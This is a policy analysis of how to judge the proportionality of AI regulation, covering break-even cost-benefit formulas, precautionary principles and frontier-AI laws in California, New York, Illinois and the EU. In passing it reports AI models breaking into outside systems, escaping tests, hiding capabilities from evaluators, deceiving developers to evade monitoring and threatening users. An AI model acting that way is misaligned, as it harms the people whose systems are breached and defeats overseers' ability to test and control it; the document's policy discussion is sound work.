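The legal test does not determine how much protection is worth its cost. The UK Supreme Court described the individual's rights and the community's interests as "incommensurate values", meaning they have no common unit. Cost-benefit analysis uses money as a common unit. Since 1993, US federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations, as Robinson explains in *Guidance Is Not Enough*.

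When an agency cannot estimate a rule's benefits, it can work out how large they would have to be to justify the costs. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, discusses this method, called break-even analysis, which he often encountered as head of the White House office that reviews regulations. One of his examples is a financial rule that costs $5 billion and might avert a $1 trillion crisis. The rule's expected benefits would equal its costs if it had a 1 in 200 chance of averting the crisis.

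For AI it helps to split that chance into two parts, namely how likely the catastrophe is and how much of the risk the measure removes. Let *p* be the yearly probability of catastrophe, *L* the loss if it happens, *r* the share of the risk that the measure removes, and *C* the measure's yearly cost, including any benefits of AI that people lose because of it. Without the measure, the expected yearly loss is *p* × *L*. The measure saves a share *r* of that, so it is worth having if *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *C*. It breaks even when

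*p* = *C* / (*r* × *L*).

These figures are invented to show how the formula works. An audit rule costs $500 million a year and removes 10 percent of the risk of a $1 trillion loss. It breaks even at a yearly probability of 0.5 percent, or one catastrophe in 200 years. A moratorium on frontier development costs $500 billion a year and removes 80 percent of the same risk. It breaks even at 62.5 percent, so it is worth its cost only if catastrophe is more likely than not within the year. If the loss were $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual output, the moratorium would break even at 0.625 percent.

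| Illustrative measure | Break-even probability if the loss is $1 trillion | Break-even probability if the loss is $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Audit rule that removes 10 percent of the risk | 0.5 percent a year | 0.005 percent a year |
| Audit rule that removes 1 percent | 5 percent a year | 0.05 percent a year |
| Moratorium that removes 80 percent | 62.5 percent a year | 0.625 percent a year |
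| Moratorium that removes 20 percent | Never breaks even | 2.5 percent a year |

The answer depends mostly on *L* and *r*, and nobody can measure either well. Evaluators might miss the dangerous capability, which would make *r* small for the audit. A moratorium in one country might send development abroad, or it might only postpone the catastrophe, in which case the risk would return when the moratorium ended.

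A measure that passes the break-even test may still be disproportionate if a cheaper one would remove most of the same risk. Economists can apply the necessity step by comparing a measure's extra protection with its extra cost. The moratorium removes 70 percentage points more of the risk than the audit, for an extra $499.5 billion. If the loss would be $100 trillion, the extra protection is worth that cost only if the yearly probability of the loss exceeds about 0.71 percent, somewhat higher than the 0.625 percent for the moratorium alone.

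The formula can still rule out some arguments. Several US laws and bills treat a loss of $1 billion as catastrophic. If that were the worst possible loss, the audit rule could save at most $100 million a year, even if catastrophe were certain, and would cost five times as much. Supporters therefore have to show that much larger losses are possible or that audits have other benefits, such as fewer ordinary data breaches.

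Sunstein suggests borrowing values from cases where agencies have already set them. In 2014, US agencies valued a life at about $9 million, based on evidence that people would pay about $90 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. At that value, an epidemic that killed 100,000 people would cost $900 billion in lives alone. Biology experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic of at least that size at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent with highly capable AI. If AI adds those 1.2 percentage points, the $500 million audit rule breaks even by removing about 5 percent of the added risk. The laboratory trial of 2025 models gives some reason to think AI adds much less, in which case the audit would have to remove a far larger share of the added risk to break even.

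### What if the loss has no limit?

Valuing 8 billion lives at $9 million each puts the loss from human extinction at $72,000 trillion, and the moratorium then breaks even at less than 0.001 percent a year. Even the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100 exceeds this, at about 0.005 percent a year if spread evenly. But if the loss is $100 trillion, the AI experts' higher estimate of 3 percent, or about 0.04 percent a year, falls far short of the 0.625 percent required. The choice of *L* therefore matters more than the disagreement between the two groups of forecasters. The $9 million figure is a poor guide to that choice, because it comes from small risks that people accept for themselves and was not meant for valuing human extinction.

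*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2008) gives conditions under which the expected loss from a catastrophe has no upper limit, even though the catastrophe is very unlikely. Weitzman calls this result the "dismal theorem".

The theorem depends on how quickly probabilities fall as losses grow. Suppose that a $1 trillion loss has a 1 percent chance, a $10 trillion loss a 0.1 percent chance, a $100 trillion loss a 0.01 percent chance, and so on. Each adds $10 billion to the expected loss, so the total keeps growing as larger losses are included. If the probability instead fell a hundredfold at each step, each addition would be a tenth of the previous one, and the total would settle at about $11 billion. Statisticians call both distributions fat-tailed because their probabilities fall more slowly than exponentially as losses grow, but only the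 first makes the expected loss unlimited.

Weitzman argued that allowing for our ignorance makes extreme outcomes more likely than a simple model would suggest. People have never seen an extreme catastrophe, so they have to estimate from limited data how widely outcomes might vary, and that estimate could be badly wrong. Further learning does not fully remove this effect. His theorem measures harm in welfare rather than money. People cannot lose more money than they own, but in the kind of model the theorem uses, the harm from each further loss grows without limit as they approach having nothing.

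Nordhaus (2010), another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the shape of the uncertainty and how strongly society dislikes risk. For example, if extinction counts as an enormous but finite loss, the expected loss is finite too. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind the theorem than to its particular formal version.

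An infinite loss would be useless as a guide to policy because it would justify any measure that reduced the risk at all, whatever the cost. It could also justify opposite measures, since one person could argue that a moratorium prevents extinction by AI and another that faster AI progress prevents extinction by a pandemic. Still, a cost-benefit analysis of AI should not leave out the worst cases just because they are improbable, and it should show how much its result depends on them.

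British safety regulation offers a practical way to handle this problem. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that in a standard risk assessment even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe would make the severity look infinite. The UK requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that whoever is responsible for a risk must keep reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This favours safety without demanding unlimited spending. But somebody still has to estimate *r*, the improvement the money would buy.

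### Disputed probabilities

Published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ so much that an analyst can reach almost any conclusion about proportionality by choosing among them. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses a 75 percent chance of catastrophe in a worked example where AI improves at full speed for 18 months. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent. These judgements concern different events over different periods, so they are not competing estimates of the same risk.

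*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models starting probabilities of disaster of 75 percent and 25 percent, which it describes as scenarios, not estimates. When outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, the first probability falls to 40 percent and the second to 10 percent. The regime is equally strong in both cases, but it removes 47 percent of the risk in the first and 60 percent in the second, because a very dangerous situation offers many chances for disaster and a regime that prevents one may not prevent the next. So *r* depends on *p* as well as on the measure, and analysts who disagree about *p* will often disagree about *r* too.

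Comparing measures may be more reliable than judging any one of them alone. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* varied the starting probability widely, and the risk that remained after a 12-month pause ranged from 1.9 to 57.2 percent. Its comparisons between rules for spending on safety changed less. A government may be able to tell which of two measures reduces the danger more cheaply even if it doesn't know whether that danger is 2 percent or 50 percent.

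Overestimating a risk can also do harm. *Dark Speculation* (2025) discusses what happens if a regulator or insurer dramatically overestimates the probability or severity of a catastrophe. This could lead it to prohibit or delay useful technology needlessly, while an underestimate could leave people unprotected. The precautionary principle, which says that a lack of full proof is no reason to put off protection, makes underestimates less likely but overestimates more likely.

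### Who pays and who benefits

A measure can pass a cost-benefit test and still be unfair, because the test adds up gains and losses regardless of who bears them. Developers and their customers would pay for an audit, but it would also protect people in other countries who never use the product. A moratorium might deprive patients of a medicine that AI would have helped to discover. Without one, people who own no shares in an AI company would bear much of the danger.

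Economists disagree about whether to correct for this. US guidance from 2003 described the most efficient option as the one with the largest net benefits, "ignoring distributional effects". In a draft revision, OMB (2023), the White House budget office, proposed counting those effects where agencies could put a value on them. The economist Kenkel objected that the draft departed from standard practice, which aims to find out whether a regulation corrects a market failure and makes the economy more efficient.

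Officials must also weigh values they cannot easily price. Sunstein describes a US rule requiring rear-view cameras in cars. The Department of Transportation expected it to cost $546 million to $620 million and bring measurable benefits of only $265 million to $396 million. It went ahead anyway, partly because many of the victims were small children and some of the drivers were their own parents. A government could reason the same way about AI, for instance by giving extra weight to harm people cannot avoid. But Sunstein would want it to state how much extra weight is needed to justify the decision, so that others can judge whether that is reasonable.

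### Reversibility and learning

The break-even formula treats each year separately, so it misses how one decision affects the next. A measure that produces information can be worth far more than the harm it directly prevents.

Suppose, again for illustration, that a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, and that officials think its yearly probability is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 2 percent. Imposing the $500 billion moratorium immediately brings an expected net gain of $340 billion a year. If an audit could first reveal which probability was right, the government would impose the moratorium only in the dangerous case, and the expected gain would rise to $550 billion a year. The knowledge is therefore worth $210 billion a year, or 420 times the cost of the audit. But waiting a year for the result would forgo the $340 billion expected from an immediate moratorium. Whether to wait depends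 on how long the audit takes and how reliable it is, and any real audit would leave some uncertainty about the probability.

Reversibility matters for the same reason. A government that can easily repeal a rule loses less by acting early if new evidence shows the rule was a mistake. Courts can also respond to new evidence. The UK Supreme Court explained that judges assess proportionality on the facts at the time of the case, not those at the time the government adopted the measure. An AI law that was proportionate in 2026 could therefore become disproportionate if the danger fades, and one that seemed excessive could become easier to defend if the danger grows.

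### Six criteria for comparing responses

The legal test and cost-benefit analysis overlap considerably. Together with reversibility and learning, they give six criteria for assessing rules, public investment, civil liability and criminal law.

1. Severity and likelihood of harm. How bad could the harm be, and how probable is it? The answer should separate recorded harm from test results and forecasts.
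2. Effectiveness. How much of the risk would the measure remove, after allowing for evasion, developers in other countries and harm that it only postpones?
3. Availability of a milder measure. Could something cheaper or less intrusive achieve nearly as much? The extra protection has to justify the extra burden.
4. Cost, including lost benefits. What would compliance and enforcement cost, which useful products would people lose or get later, and who would bear these losses? Criminal punishment also takes away liberty and reputation, so it has to meet further conditions about blame.
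5. Reversibility. If the measure proves mistaken, how quickly can the state withdraw it, and what damage would remain? The same question applies to doing nothing.
6. What the measure teaches. Would it produce evidence about how dangerous the models are or which safeguards work, and would that evidence arrive in time to affect the next decision?

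## Should governments act before the harm is proven?

AI developers release more capable models every few months, but researchers take much longer to find out what harm those models do. Governments must therefore either act on incomplete evidence, and perhaps entrench bad rules, or wait while people may suffer serious harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the evidence dilemma. Major legislation also takes years to pass, so a law written for today's models will mostly apply to later ones.

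Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) warn more strongly about the danger of waiting in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They quote an earlier edition of the international report, which warned that a sudden leap in capabilities could make it impossible to reduce the risk. Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for their advice in September 2024, the month he vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047. They recommended rules that produce evidence, such as disclosure requirements. A follow-up from the Carnegie Endowment, *Trust but Verify* (2026), describes California's Senate Bill 53 as such a rule. It adds that some risks that were hypothetical a year earlier, such as models breaking into outside databases, are now documented.

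### Two versions of the precautionary principle

The weak version of the precautionary principle appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under this version, where damage could be serious or irreversible, governments should not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. They must still decide which measures to take and whether those measures are worth their cost.

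The strong version of the precautionary principle requires the state to restrict any activity that might cause serious harm until its supporters prove that it is safe. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, comes close to this version because it places the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity.

Sunstein accepted the weak version of the precautionary principle but argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version is self-defeating, because precautions carry risks too. A ban on new frontier models, for example, might deprive security teams of a tool that finds software flaws before attackers do. Nobody can prove that the ban is safe, so the strong principle forbids the ban as well as the models. In his view, people overlook this because they notice some dangers and ignore others.

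The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) by limiting when the principle applies. He started from a rule called maximin, which says to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is the least bad. Applied to everything, maximin is absurdly cautious, and nobody who followed it would cross a road. Drawing on the philosopher John Rawls, Gardiner argued that it is reasonable when three conditions hold:

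1. The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities.
2. They care little about what they might gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could lead to outcomes that nobody could accept.

He added that the threat must be realistic, so that people cannot invoke the principle against any disaster they can imagine.

### Does advanced AI meet Gardiner's conditions?

Estimates of the probability of losing control of AI are unreliable, since they differ widely and rest on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the precautionary principle for AI, but their view that such estimates are guesses helps show that Gardiner's first condition, unreliable probabilities, is met. By contrast, insurers and police have years of data on ordinary cybercrime, so governments can use cost-benefit analysis for it.

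The condition about gains is much harder to meet. People care a great deal about new medicines and higher incomes, and someone with an incurable disease may care about a new medicine more than anything else. But how much people would have to give up depends on the measure. The public would give up almost nothing if a developer had to secure its most dangerous model against theft, but could give up a lot under a moratorium of several years.

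Human extinction or an engineered epidemic would be unacceptable, but maximin favours caution only if the cautious option has a better worst case. If one country stopped developing advanced AI and a less careful one carried on, the catastrophe might still happen, and the country that stopped might have fewer defences against it.

The main dispute is whether the threat is realistic. The break-ins of 2026 make the early steps of a loss of control easier to believe, but they don't show that a system could resist a determined effort to shut it down.

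Gardiner's principle is therefore a good argument for cheap safeguards on the most capable models. It is a much weaker argument for a long moratorium, unless other countries join and the public would accept the lost benefits. Sunstein ended up fairly close to this position. He proposed a separate principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that regulators also consider the cost and dangers of the precautions.

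### When waiting pays

Another case for caution comes from economics and does use probabilities. If people are still learning whether a technology is dangerous, and could not easily give it up later, they may gain by adopting it slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model this situation in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*.

In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology might turn out to be disastrous. If the disaster comes, some of the sectors that switched cannot switch back. Nobody knows in advance whether it will come, but each year without one makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous. A sector should switch once

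extra output this year > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × *L*.

Here *μ* is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, *λ* is the yearly rate at which disaster occurs if the technology is disastrous, *η* is the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and *L* is the total future loss from being stuck.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with an example in which the starting probability of a disaster is 20 percent and the average wait, if one is coming, is 20 years. The chance of being stuck with the new technology is 50 percent. Yearly damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent.

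After 20 years without a disaster, *μ* has fallen to about 8 percent, and the new technology produces about 13 percent more than the old one. By the formula, the expected yearly loss in the least dangerous sector is about 11 percent of the old technology's output, less than the 13 percent gain, so that sector should switch. In the most dangerous sector the expected loss is about 78 percent, so that sector should wait. The whole economy takes about 40 years to switch.

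If the new technology grows by 3.8 percent a year instead, the best course is even slower, taking almost 60 years. Faster growth favours a slower course because, in the model, a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. A few years' delay also matters less when the benefits will keep growing quickly long afterwards.

Private companies would switch to the new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax on each sector's use of the technology could correct this. If the government cannot set a separate tax for each sector, it can still help by barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

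The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrations, and the real values are hugely uncertain, according to the paper. The model also assumes that people learn about the technology at the same rate no matter how few sectors use it. If people learn mainly by using it, a government should allow early trials in a few places.

A more serious problem is that a period without accidents may not show that a technology is safe. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. The shuttle stayed much the same from one flight to the next, whereas a new AI model may have abilities that its predecessors lacked. In that case, their good record is weak evidence that the new model is safe.

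In the model, the benefit of waiting comes from society delaying its adoption of the technology. A government that puts off regulation while companies install AI everywhere gets none of that benefit, so the model doesn't support waiting to regulate. It also doesn't show whether governments should halt AI research, because it is about the use of a technology.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

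When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said that California's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". In a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani and 16 co-authors similarly wanted risks to meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopted policies that required a heavy commitment.

Casper and colleagues replied that the existing evidence is a biased sample. Developers choose what to disclose. For example, Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023. Researchers also tend to study whatever is easy to measure, and AI companies employ or fund many of them. If a government demands strong evidence before it makes companies disclose anything, it may never get that evidence.

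Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, such as by banning the release of a certain model. Process regulation governs how developers go about their work, for instance by making them register models, assess risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but regard it as a reason to adopt process rules sooner.

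They list 15 process rules that would produce evidence, including independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of these rules in February 2025, while the United States and the United Kingdom had each adopted one, a government AI institute. Companies may not document dangers voluntarily, they write, because lawyers commonly advise them to be careful about putting dangers in writing, since an injured person's lawyer could use the documents in court.

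Anthropic's break-ins support this argument, because the only evidence of them was in the company's own records, and the company did not at first know it was there. A legislature that required this evidence before acting would have had to wait for the company to find it.

But process rules create work for developers. Casper and colleagues call the paperwork for registering models negligible, which is plausible for registration but less so for an independent assessment of every frontier model. They reply that the leading developers have already promised to carry out the most burdensome items. They also argue that if disclosure leads to stricter rules later, as some fear, it will be because legislators found the information persuasive, which is how evidence-based policy should work.

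The two sides are now closer than their argument suggests. In *Science* in 2025, Bommasani and 19 co-authors wrote that evidence should inform policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. Five of them also led or wrote the California report, which takes the same view. It counts simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence, because people can know that a nuclear weapon would do terrible harm without watching one explode. The two sides still disagree about how much evidence costly substantive rules should require, and neither has set a clear standard.

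### What earlier technologies suggest

Bommasani and colleagues compare AI with several older technologies, and their best example of acting too late is the internet, whose designers built it for a small, trusted community. Researchers were already calling for better computer security in the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that was supposed to count the machines online. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the underlying weaknesses remained, and they became much harder to fix as businesses and the public came to depend on the network.

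Tobacco and oil companies had evidence of harm and hid it. Studies in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, and the tobacco companies' own research confirmed the danger, yet the companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on cigarette packets. ExxonMobil's scientists predicted global warming fairly accurately while the company publicly treated such forecasts as speculation. Both cases are strong arguments for making companies disclose what they know, but weaker arguments for acting when nobody has evidence of harm.

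Seat belts show that a safety rule need not ruin an industry. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, and the US government required belts in new cars from 1968, over the car industry's opposition. Belts have since saved more than 8,900 lives a year, and cars are still affordable. But by 1968 people had been dying in car crashes for decades, so legislators knew what harm they were trying to prevent.

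All these dangers turned out to be real, which biases the comparison towards early action. A fairer test would also include feared technologies that proved safe and early rules that did lasting damage. Bommasani and colleagues warn that AI differs from most of their cases because it crosses borders easily and individuals cannot opt out of its effects on society.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a technology adds beyond what people could already do without it. If a model gives someone instructions for making a poison that any search engine would also find, its marginal risk is small, even if the answer looks alarming. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers put this measure at the centre of their decisions. The investor Martin Casado goes further, arguing that governments should keep to existing regulation until they understand AI's marginal risks (reported by Casper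 and colleagues).

The laboratory trial of 2025 models tested marginal risk directly, because its comparison group had internet access. Few such trials exist because they are slow and expensive. Casper and colleagues add that any estimate of future marginal risk will be partly speculative, so a government that follows Casado's advice strictly could wait indefinitely to act.

The result also depends on what the new model is compared with. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers compare it with existing AI models as well as with older technology. Suppose each of ten successive models makes an attack 10 percent more likely to succeed than the one before. Every developer can truthfully say its model adds little, but by the tenth release the attack is about 2.6 times as likely to succeed as it was before the first. A regulator can avoid this problem by comparing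 new models with a fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI.

### Rules that tighten when the evidence arrives

A government can also decide in advance what evidence would justify stricter rules. Several developers already make voluntary if-then commitments to add specified safeguards or stop development if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous capability. A law could make such commitments binding, and it could use an incident as the trigger instead of a test result.

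The burden of proof can decide whether a law applies. Suppose a law covers any model that at least doubles novices' success at laboratory tasks needed to build a virus, compared with the internet alone. The developer of a covered model must let only vetted users ask for that kind of help, monitor use in real time and protect the model against theft. The 2025 trial's estimate was about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The law would not cover the model if the regulator had to prove that success doubled, but it would if the developer had to rule out a doubling, because the range extends above 2.

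Developers have sometimes put that burden on themselves. In May 2025, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. But under a voluntary commitment, the developer also decides when safeguards are required, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no established way for anyone else to check such decisions before a model's release.

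The main objection to triggers is that they may fire too late. A model that recognises a test may hide what it can do. Trials with people take months, by which time newer models may be in use. A trigger that applies only at release would have missed one of the models that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not released it. Incident triggers are slower still. Anthropic took months to find the earliest of its break-ins.

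One remedy is to set a warning threshold below the level considered dangerous, as Google does in its safety framework. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed Google's early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, which meant that a version released within months might reach the level Google considers critical. A lower threshold gives more time to prepare but produces more false alarms, each of which delays a useful product. No threshold helps if the test misses the capability. Rules triggered by incidents can't help prevent a catastrophe that could happen only once unless smaller incidents come first.

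### Expiry dates and reviews

Triggers tighten rules when evidence of danger appears. Governments also need a way to loosen or replace rules that prove mistaken. A sunset clause makes a law expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. A review clause requires officials to evaluate the law by a set date, but the law stays in force unless the legislature changes it.

The choice between a sunset clause and a review clause depends on what should happen if the legislature does nothing. The 1994 US ban on many semi-automatic assault weapons lapsed after ten years because Congress did not renew it. An AI law with a sunset clause could lapse too, even if the danger had grown, and companies that disliked the law would only have to block its renewal. With a review clause, the law would stay in force unless its opponents won a vote to repeal it. A sunset clause therefore suits a burdensome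 emergency measure, such as a temporary moratorium, while a review clause suits a light reporting duty.

If no catastrophe has happened by the time a law is reviewed, the law may have prevented one, or there may never have been much danger. To tell which, reviewers would need other evidence, such as test results, near misses and comparisons with countries that have no such law. Requiring developers to report test results and near misses makes the review more reliable.

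US regulators already re-evaluate approved pesticides as scientific knowledge changes. AI laws may need more thorough revision, because even the measure they use to decide which models to cover can become obsolete. Compute thresholds, for example, count only the computation used in training, but developers now also improve models by giving them more computation when they answer questions. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend that governments be able to replace the measure as well as adjust the threshold.

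## What does the law already require of AI developers?

Four laws set the main duties of frontier developers in the United States and Europe. The EU's AI Act has applied to makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) take effect on 1 January 2027. All four consist mostly of process rules, not limits on what a developer may build.

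A hypothetical example shows what these laws require. Northfield, a San Francisco company with annual revenue of $20 billion, trains a new model in early 2027 using 3 × 10²⁶ operations and releases it in the United States and Europe in June.

### Which models and companies count

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ (100 trillion trillion) operations. Most of its duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that made such a model and, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the RAISE Act, uses the same two thresholds. Illinois does too, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

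The EU's threshold is ten times lower and has no revenue test. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most capable models. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, and may then argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Northfield's model is well over both thresholds.

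A developer can estimate before training begins whether a model will cross a legal threshold. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of a word) of training data. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is nine times the EU threshold but just under the American one. SB 53 also counts any later fine-tuning, so another 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations would bring the model under that law.

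This predictability is the main advantage of a compute threshold. But computation is only a rough guide to danger, which is the threshold's main weakness, and it becomes a worse guide as developers learn to get the same ability from less training. They can also train a small model on a large model's answers. The AI Act's recitals count the computation used to generate such training data, but SB 53 doesn't mention it. The revenue test also leaves a gap, because a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing on sale does not count as a large frontier developer.

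SB 53's drafters accepted that compute thresholds were an imperfect starting point, according to The Independent's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs landmark bill creating AI safety measures* (2025). The California report that preceded the law had recommended also considering other factors, such as risk evaluations and how widely people use a model (Jackson, *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*, 2025). SB 53 instead requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold itself unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

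### What Northfield must write and publish

Before it releases the model, Northfield needs a "frontier AI framework", a public document describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics listed in SB 53, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it uses outside evaluators. Northfield must review the framework at least once a year.

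Northfield must also follow its framework, so breaking a promise in it violates the law. But SB 53 doesn't set a minimum level of safety. Northfield could write that it will test whether each model can help with biological weapons and stop the release if the results are bad, or it could write something much vaguer. It may also weaken the framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York requires slightly more, because a developer there must describe "in detail" how it handles each topic.

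Northfield must publish a transparency report with each new model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The "system cards" that leading developers already publish can serve as this report. The company may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes what it left out and keeps the full text for five years. Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk are unlawful unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

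The transparency report is due only when people outside the company get to use the model. For models used only internally, Northfield must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment every three months. It can choose another reasonable schedule, although in New York the regulator must agree to it. This duty matters because some of the models involved in the worst incidents of 2026 were available only internally.

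SB 53 defines catastrophic risk quite narrowly. The definition covers only single incidents that cause more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades human control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. An attack on a power grid by criminals who closely directed the model would probably not qualify. The definition also excludes information that people could get in much the same form without an AI model, so the law considers the risk a model adds compared with having no AI model.

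New York also bars Northfield from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model there unless it has given the state a current statement of its ownership and contacts. Northfield must pay a share of the regulator's costs as well.

### What the EU adds

The three state laws let a developer decide which tests to run. Article 55 of the AI Act requires Northfield to evaluate its model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Northfield must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Other provisions of the Act require technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

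The EU's code of practice turns these duties into specific steps. A company that signs it has to send the Commission a safety framework and a report on each model's risks and safeguards, and in many cases has to bring in outside evaluators. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, but a company that doesn't sign has to find another way to show that it meets these duties. Developers that sign still propose their own criteria for how much risk is acceptable. The Commission can challenge those criteria, but it isn't clear that any state regulator in the US can do the same.

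### When an incident must be reported

Suppose that in August 2027 Northfield's agents escape from a test and break into a hospital supplier's computers. Nobody is hurt, and repairs cost $2 million. Under SB 53, Northfield has to report only a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

1. someone gains access to a model's parameters, or steals or alters them, and this results in death or injury;
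2. a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
3. the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Northfield's break-in could qualify only under the fourth heading, and the company could argue that its agents passed through a faulty barrier without deceiving anyone. OpenAI could have said the same about the attack on Hugging Face. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that advocates of stronger regulation want a lower reporting threshold that would cover such hacks. The theft of a complete frontier model would not be reportable either, unless somebody was hurt or another heading applied. SB 53's whistleblower provisions use a broader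 definition that includes thefts that damage property.

If a patient died because of the break-in, Northfield would have 15 days from discovering the incident to report it in California. New York allows 72 hours from when the company has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. Illinois also allows 72 hours, and reports go to its emergency management agency and attorney general, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). All three states cut the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

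The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Its code of practice allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Northfield would probably have to report its hospital break-in within five days if the model was on sale in Europe. The Act's requirements are less clear for a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory.

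A deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident does little if the developer isn't looking for incidents. For example, a 72-hour rule would not have made Anthropic search its records for the April break-ins any sooner.

The state can also learn about problems from employees. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act. If an employee shows that reporting probably contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This protection covers only employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a software engineer who happens to notice a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

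### Who checks the developer's claims?

Illinois is the first state to require an audit, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 1 January 2028, Northfield must hire an independent auditor every year. According to the technology vendor Carahsoft, the auditor can have no financial interest in Northfield, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. The auditor checks whether Northfield has followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily.

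California passed two laws in September 2026 to prepare for AI audits. SB 813 sets up a system for recognising independent verification organisations, which assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and to finish the main work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. California still doesn't require Northfield to hire an auditor.

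| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act (systemic risk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties 1 January 2028 | Duties 2 August 2025; Commission can fine from 2 August 2026 |
| Training computation | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁵ (a presumption) |
| Revenue test for full duties | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | None |
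| Published documents | Safety framework; transparency report for each model | The same, with more detail in the framework | Safety framework; transparency report for each model | Summary of training data; other documents go to regulators |
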